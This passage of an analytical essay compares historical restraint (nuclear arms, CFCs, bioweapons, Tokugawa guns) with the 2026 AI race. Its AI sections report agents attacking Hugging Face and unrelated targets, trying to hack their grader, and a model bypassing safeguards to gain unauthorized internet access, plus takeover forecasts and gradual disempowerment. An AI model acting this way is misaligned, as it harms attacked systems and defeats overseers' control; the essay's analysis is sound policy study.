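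The size of the nuclear arsenals is better evidence of a trap than their existence. Kristensen and colleagues observe that only the United States and Russia see a need for more than a few hundred warheads. If a few hundred are enough to deter an attack, most of the 70,300 warheads were a response to the rival's stockpile and made neither superpower much safer.

Rivals can observe one another's nuclear arsenals only roughly. Most nuclear states publish almost nothing about their stockpiles, and in early 2026 France announced it would stop releasing its figures. Outside analysts can still estimate stockpiles from public information, historical records and occasional leaks.

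### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap industrial gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Their use fits the many-actor trap described earlier. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to cut production and consumption on a schedule and to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. The trade restrictions made it costly for a country to leave the cuts to others. Countries eventually phased out almost 95 per cent of CFC use (Gareau, 2010, *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out versus the delayed methyl bromide phase-out*).

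Leading chemical firms first opposed an international agreement on CFCs and later backed it (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). Jehn (2026) writes that they changed position only after finding substitutes. DuPont, an American company with about a quarter of the world market, had identified a leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers new and more profitable markets while CFCs were becoming less profitable. They also credit the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation with contributing to the change.

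Other producers had less to gain from restricting CFCs. According to Jehn, Japan, France, Italy, Britain and the Soviet Union opposed restrictions because they were major producers, and many developing countries did so because they wanted to keep the option of using CFCs later.

The Montreal Protocol also helped to create the substitutes for CFCs. Dugoua (2021) compared molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that had similar uses but were unrelated to ozone. After states signed the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500 per cent. This is compatible with the view that the prospect of substitutes helped make the treaty possible. DuPont knew by 1980 that a replacement was possible, but firms had much more reason to develop replacements once governments had guaranteed a market. An agreement may therefore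 require a plausible substitute, but the substitute may not need to be cheap yet.

The rules were easier to enforce because few companies produced the gases. American regulators estimated that controlling every use would take 32 staff and cost firms $300 million a year in paperwork. Instead, they gave tradable permits to producers and importers, which took four staff and cost firms $2.4 million, according to Resources' *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*. Smugglers still brought in illegal CFCs, but the treaty could work despite some cheating because each illegal shipment added only a little to the damage.

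### The Biological Weapons Convention

A little cheating matters much more with a weapon that can spread from person to person. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and no state now claims to have them or want them. But the treaty has no formal system of verification, as the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* explains.

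The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the Soviet Union began a large new one at about the same time. The Soviet programme continued for nearly two decades after the Biological Weapons Convention, at five military sites and almost 50 research institutes and factories, many of which claimed to do civilian work. Western governments learned its full extent only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. In 1990 the United States and Britain formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. When Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme, brought the Soviet reply to the foreign ministry, the deputy minister told him he knew that nothing in the reply was true.

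Suspicion of the United States may have encouraged the Soviet breach. In the late 1960s the United States ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" in a book described in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They think it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never really stopped. If so, part of the problem was an assurance game, in which inspection could have helped. But the Soviet government may also have wanted the weapons whatever it believed about the Americans. According to Zilinskas, it hoped that genetic engineering would produce strains more useful in war than natural ones.

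The American decision to give up biological weapons shows that a state can abandon a weapon without proof that its rival has done the same. One common explanation is that biological weapons were unpredictable and added little to a nuclear arsenal. But the Soviet Union also had a nuclear arsenal, and it continued to develop biological weapons.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan probably did not give up firearms, although it is the most famous example of a society renouncing a useful weapon. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese stopped using firearms for over 200 years after 1637 and returned to the sword. Writers on arms control have often repeated the story. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) reports that Japanese historians reject it because the archives contradict it.

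In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to hand over their weapons, including firearms. In practice, officials mainly restricted the carrying of swords, which marked a man as a warrior. Peasants kept guns to hunt and protect their crops from animals. In 1687, peasants in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. The 955 households of the Shiiba mountain villages had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836.

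Violence with guns declined after Toyotomi unified Japan. Villages and domains had fought each other for over a century before then. Afterwards, courts settled many disputes, and an ordinance of 1610 threatened to annihilate any village that used guns, bows or spears to fight over land or water. Lords and peasants also informally understood that neither would shoot at the other. Villages registered guns, decided who could be trusted with them and sealed those no longer in use.

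Perrin was right that military interest in guns faded. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog essay by lupusyonderboy, notes that gun orders fell steeply in the eighteenth century, though it also quotes the historian Peter Lorge calling Perrin's view "simply wrong". Japan was at peace and faced few foreign threats, so its rulers had little reason to improve their weapons. Japan is therefore evidence that peace and a strong state can control how people use a dangerous technology, but poor evidence that people will abandon one while rivals still threaten them.

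### Which conditions go with restraint

The table compares the seven cases. Several entries are judgements on which historians disagree.

| Case | Gain to an adopter | Cost of general adoption | Could a non-adopter survive? | Could others see adoption? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early farming | Larger, better-armed groups | Probably more work and worse health | Seldom on good land | Yes | Spread from a few origins |
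| Muskets in New Zealand | Protection and conquest | An unknown share of about 20,000 deaths | Often not, early in the wars | Yes, at least in battle | All tribes armed, then fought to exhaustion |
| Guns in West Africa | Captives to sell, perhaps protection | More raiding and enslavement | Unclear | Partly | Gunpowder imports and slave exports moved together |
| Nuclear weapons | Deterrence and influence | Huge expense and a risk of nuclear war | Yes, in most cases | Roughly | Race to 70,300 warheads, then partial cuts |
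| CFCs | Cheap coolants and sprays | Loss of ozone | Yes | Mostly, through producers | Almost complete phase-out |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain military value | Risk of accidents and epidemics | Yes | Hardly at all | Treaty, with a large secret breach |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Hunting, with little military value in peacetime | More private violence | Yes, while peace lasted | Yes, through village registers | People kept guns but seldom fought with them |

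The cases differ most clearly in whether refusing the technology threatened survival. Where refusal could mean losing one's land or life, as with farming and muskets, adoption spread and no agreement stopped it. Restraint was greatest where an actor could refuse and carry on much as before. This fits the models, because a weak military advantage makes adoption less likely to be the best choice regardless of what others do.

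Cheap substitutes have a similar effect because they reduce what an actor gives up by holding back. Countries could phase out CFCs to protect the ozone layer without giving up refrigerators. Gareau's comparison with methyl bromide is useful because this pesticide was phased out more slowly under the same treaty and institutions. He attributes much of the success with CFCs to the profits available to their producers.

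A technology with few producers is easier to control, but somebody must also want to control it. Māori and West African buyers depended largely on European traders for guns, and the traders could have stopped selling them. But the traders profited from each sale, and other people suffered most of the deaths. A small number of producers can also organize against a treaty, as the CFC industry did at first.

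Verification seems to matter most when one cheat can do great harm. Illegal CFCs did not ruin the Montreal Protocol, but the secret Soviet weapons programme defeated much of the purpose of the Biological Weapons Convention. Seeing what rivals have is not enough to produce restraint, since a tribe that could see its neighbour's muskets had more reason to buy its own.

Seven cases cannot show which of these conditions is necessary or how much each one matters. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, so at least nine combinations have no example here. The CFC case met all four conditions, so it cannot show on its own which were needed. The cases also overlap, since three involve guns and two involve the same superpowers in the same decades. And when states have given up a technology, it is easy to infer from this that its military advantage was weak. The comparison is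 more useful for checking the models than for making predictions.

### The cases that are missing

Societies that refused a technology and were destroyed left fewer records than those that adopted it. Bowles notes, for example, that farming societies drove out or eliminated many foragers who had lived on coasts and rivers rich in fish and game, and that no data exist to estimate how much food those foragers got for an hour's work. His figures come from foragers who survived until recently, often on poorer land. The missing data probably make foraging look less productive than it was, so in this case the gap strengthens his conclusion.

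The loss of historical evidence can make refusal look both rarer and safer than it was. Suppose 100 societies encounter a new weapon, and half of them refuse it. If conquerors destroy 40 of the 50 refusers and all trace of them, a historian will find 50 adopters and 10 refusers. It will seem that 83 per cent of societies adopted the weapon and that every refuser survived. In fact, only half adopted it, and four in five refusers perished.

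Some gaps in the historical record make restraint look rarer than it was, and others make it look more successful. If officials considered a weapon and quietly decided against it, there may be no programme for a historian to study. Breaches that nobody has exposed, meanwhile, are counted as compliance. If no Soviet scientists had defected, the Biological Weapons Convention might now seem to have worked without verification.

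The sample cannot include a technology that ended civilization because, as explained earlier, no one would be left to study it. The cases can therefore show how people behave when rivals adopt a harmful technology, but not how often that behaviour ends in total ruin. The nuclear entry is the most provisional, because a single large nuclear war would make its listed outcome, "partial cuts", out of date.

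## The present AI race compared with the models

The race to build more capable AI is still under way, so its outcome can't yet be compared with those of historical cases. The leading competitors include OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google, and Elon Musk's xAI. The models in earlier sections suggest that such rivals will cut back on safety under pressure and be reluctant to pause alone. They also suggest that rivals will hold back more readily when a danger is visible and would harm all of them.

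The events of 2026 somewhat support each prediction, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment because nobody can observe how the same companies would have acted without rivals. The companies' AI systems also became much more capable that year, which alone could have changed how the companies acted.

### Safety under pressure

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead when everyone's capability is public.

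Accidents are more direct evidence than Anthropic's weaker promise, which does not prove that its models became less safe. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. He adds that similar but less severe incidents happened at other companies, including Anthropic. These failures fit the prediction, but a developer with no rivals could have made the same mistakes.

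Some people inside the industry blame competition. Amodei writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

Amodei also describes an opposing pressure, toward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that when recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, safety helps a company recruit, which is a private benefit that most of the formal models leave out.

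He concedes that this "race to the top" works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. This is the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's main objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices, and that even its best practices are woefully inadequate. The net effect depends on which part of Anthropic's behaviour its rivals copy more, and nobody has measured that.

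### Pausing alone

OpenAI stopped some of its own work at least twice in 2026. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that it paused training on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in September it paused training and evaluation of most of its most capable models after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that this model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

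Anthropic followed on 30 November by delaying its next model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also covers the delay. The company moved pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

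These decisions count against the simplest models. In a prisoner's dilemma a company never gains by pausing alone, and in an assurance game it pauses only if it expects its rivals to pause too. Yet OpenAI paused without an agreement, and later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had "a real competitive cost".

One explanation is that OpenAI was protecting itself. The maker of a system that breaks into other people's computers can face lawsuits and lose customers. The risk then resembles the setback in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, which affected only the player who took the risk. A company that stops to repair its own product may have no interest in collective restraint.

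Another explanation is that the pauses set the developers back only a little. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which UA.News says will make up part of the lost time.

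Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If developers need 120 days to build each new model with the help of the last one, and all that work stops during the wait, a 14-day rule would reduce new generations from about 3.0 to 2.7 a year, and a 90-day rule would reduce them to 1.7. The effect would be smaller in practice, because developers could keep using older models during the wait.

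Both companies remain reluctant to do much more alone. Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. OpenAI wants shared standards so that careful developers do not lose out to faster ones. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, so at least one major rival kept releasing models.

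### Restraint when danger is visible

The timing of the appeals for restraint fits the prediction about visible danger. More than 1,300 computer scientists, according to Fudenberg and Koh, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Amodei's first essay followed on 12 September. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because of the attack on Hugging Face.

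Amodei proposed that developers give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek an agreement that includes China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman's reply nor Musk's fully endorsed the plan. By late November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

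Recognizing a danger may not be enough to avoid it if nobody knows where it begins, as with the uncertain threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei has suggested checkpoints at which a model that reaches a certain capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before it could advance. Somebody would still have to decide which levels of capability should trigger a checkpoint.

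OpenAI's version has the same difficulty. The company proposes limiting how far superintelligent systems may exceed people, and raising the limit as safety methods improve. To track progress, it would publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But according to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. OpenAI also doesn't know whether its rivals' safety standards are comparable to its own.

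### Governments

Governments moved less than the companies did. Grech (2026) reports in *Dario Is Right* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days, arguing that a slowdown would give China an advantage. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes a race in which second place is worth nothing, and in the models that belief makes restraint hardest. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

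The United States and China nevertheless took small cooperative steps later that month, agreeing on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

None of these measures requires anyone to slow down. A hotline can stop an accident from turning into a war, so even rivals who intend to keep racing have reason to want a hotline. The auditors could matter more if they gave each company reliable information about the others, but they cannot punish a company that speeds up.

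Amodei's second essay therefore asks Congress for a law. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists five principles for it: compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and a power to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. In early December these were still proposals.

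### Why public statements are weak evidence

A company that fears disaster and a company that wants to hold back its rivals can both call for a slowdown. Suppose the two types are equally common, and that 90 per cent of the fearful companies and 60 per cent of the others would endorse pacing. An endorsement then raises the probability that a company is fearful from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent. If 40 per cent of the fearful companies but only 5 per cent of the others would delay a major model, a delay raises that probability from 50 per cent to 89 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why actions that hurt a company's own business deserve more weight than public statements.

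The speakers in this case had a great deal at stake. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale in history. Its share price rose by 16 per cent on the day it announced the delay, but a broker also began to recommend the shares and the company entered a major stock index that day, so the rise may not show that investors like a slower race. Musk sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Jensen Huang, who disagrees that the industry should slow down, runs Nvidia, which sells chips to the industry.

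A delay can have several causes. Each new generation of models costs more than the last, and the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argues that developers could more easily show investors a path to profit if they did not have to spend billions on an endless race. A developer could present a financial decision as a moral one, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. But a financial motive does not mean that the stated fear is false.

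### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

Calls for regulation cannot show which game the companies are playing. In both games, everyone prefers joint restraint to a joint race, so everyone has reason to support a law that binds them all. Telling the games apart requires observing behaviour that would differ between them.

| Situation | In a prisoner's dilemma | In an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
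| A company expects its rivals to race | It races | It races |
| A law with penalties would bind every company | It supports the law | It supports the law |
| Inspectors confirm that its rivals have paused, but nobody would punish it for racing | It races | It pauses too |
| It could race in secret while its rivals keep to a pause | It cheats | It keeps to the pause |

The last two situations have hardly arisen. Google's autumn releases look like defection in a prisoner's dilemma, since two of its main rivals were holding back in some respects. But Google had no inspector's report on how much they were holding back, and may have believed its own models were safe enough to release.

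Altman and Amodei seem to differ on whether reassurance is enough to stop the race. Altman wrote in September that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to begin work on safety, which is sensible if reassurance is enough. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure that everyone complies, which suggests that he expects some company to race whatever the others do. The companies may also be in different positions. If two would pause once reassured and a third would not, the third could restart the race, unless the others were far enough ahead to ignore it.

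Better evidence could come from the embedded evaluators. If they confirmed in 2027 that one company had slowed, and its rivals then slowed too without facing a penalty for refusing, that would favour an assurance game. If the rivals used the news to overtake it, that would favour a prisoner's dilemma. A company that kept extending its own pause while it could see others racing would fit neither game. Its managers might think the danger so great that pausing was better whatever anyone else did.

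### Does talk of a race create one?

Some scholars think the AI race is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of a real race from the risks of merely talking about one. Even if no one is racing yet, such talk can create insecurity and discourage the open discussion that countries need to manage a shared danger. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh raises the same worry about the claim that the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence. He argues that the claim went beyond the evidence about China's aims and could push both countries into such a race.

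The argument about race rhetoric is strongest in an assurance game, since in a prisoner's dilemma each side would race whatever it believed about the other. The rhetoric also seems to explain relations between governments better than relations between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers, and would do so however people described their competition.

An appeal for restraint can look like an attempt to get ahead when it comes from a competitor, as happened in the autumn of 2026. Amodei's plan called for cooperating with China on safety while continuing to control exports of advanced chips to the country. He regards the two as compatible because he thinks a secure American lead would give American developers time to be careful. Global Times interpreted the plan as a bid for American dominance.

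### Who gains from a slower race?

Other sceptics suspect that pacing would protect the companies already in front. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get regulators to write rules that suit the company. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, similarly argues in response to Amodei's second essay that only large laboratories can afford large legal teams, and that they would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

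Amodei answers that the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier. But his second essay does not specify the capability threshold, which would determine whether start-ups and the makers of open models had to comply. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture for a different reason. According to UA.News, he thinks capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas AI has become a prominent public issue, and business tends to lose influence over such issues.

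A joint slowdown also resembles a cartel, in which rivals agree to produce less so that they can all earn more. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. In an ordinary market such an agreement would hurt customers, but if each new model put everyone in danger, it could benefit the public while enriching the companies. Evidence that Anthropic would profit from pacing is a reason to let someone else draft the rules, but it does not show that pacing is a mistake.

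### Is the danger overstated?

If AI developers bear most of the cost of their own mistakes, they are not in a trap. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time for ordinary regulation. They also doubt that competition always rewards recklessness. They cite self-driving cars, where Cruise closed its robotaxi business after a serious accident, while the more careful Waymo expanded.

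Events in 2026 partly support them. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, as Amodei acknowledges, and OpenAI's pauses show that failures can be expensive for the company responsible. But the cars are a reassuring example only because a crash harms a few people and usually has a clear cause. A market can punish a careless developer after a small accident, but not after one that destroys the market itself.

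Amodei's more alarming claim is a forecast. In September 2026 he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar motives and greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If much stronger systems are in wide use by September 2027 and nothing like this has come close to happening, the sceptics will have a better case, but not a decisive one, because the precautions Amodei recommends might have prevented a disaster.

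### Losing influence without an accident

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition could also do lasting harm even if every AI system worked exactly as its owner wished. The paper observes that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. That need gives ordinary people influence even where they have few formal rights, since they can strike, refuse an order or move away.

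Advanced AI could remove the need for human workers and officials. Once it does a job better and more cheaply than a person, a firm that keeps people in charge loses customers, and a government that relies on slower human officials falls behind its rivals. Each replacement makes sense for whoever makes it, but together they take away people's means of pressing their demands. For instance, a government that raised most of its money from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' consent, as some governments that live on oil revenue already do.

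Losses in one area then make it harder to resist losses in another. Companies that need few workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-written news and entertainment can make the change seem natural. Kulveit and colleagues think that people might permanently lose control of their civilization without any machine plotting against them or any disaster marking the loss.

This is an adoption trap with many actors. An organization that replaces its human decision-makers with AI keeps the whole saving and bears only a tiny share of the loss of human influence. The AI Layoff Trap describes a trap with the same structure, but the shared loss is consumer spending, which a tax can restore. Lost influence may be harder to recover, because the people who want it back would need influence to get it. Embedded evaluators would not help much, since they look for models that misbehave, and people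 can lose influence even when the models behave well.

One objection to the argument is that people can hold power without being useful. Pensioners vote and shareholders collect dividends although neither group has to work, so a society that spread votes and shares widely might keep control of its machines. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that such rights last only while institutions enforce them, and that those institutions have so far depended on people. The comparison with oil also provides some evidence against the argument. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive when they no longer depend on taxpayers, at least when the rest of the economy still needs workers.

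Another objection is that people with loyal and capable AI advisers would see the danger coming. An honest adviser would still tell a firm in a prisoner's dilemma to adopt the technology, so good advice does not remove the trap. But it could help voters recognize their common interest and design a law that binds everyone, if they acted while politicians still needed their support.

How much time they would have depends on how fast and how completely AI replaces people. Earlier machines took over many tasks and left people with others, and if that continues, workers will keep much of their bargaining power. The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on AI replacing nearly all kinds of human contribution, including new ones. Early signs of this would be a lasting fall in the shares of income and tax revenue that come from wages. Neither would prove that people had lost political influence,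 so researchers would also have to check whether governments were becoming less responsive to voters.
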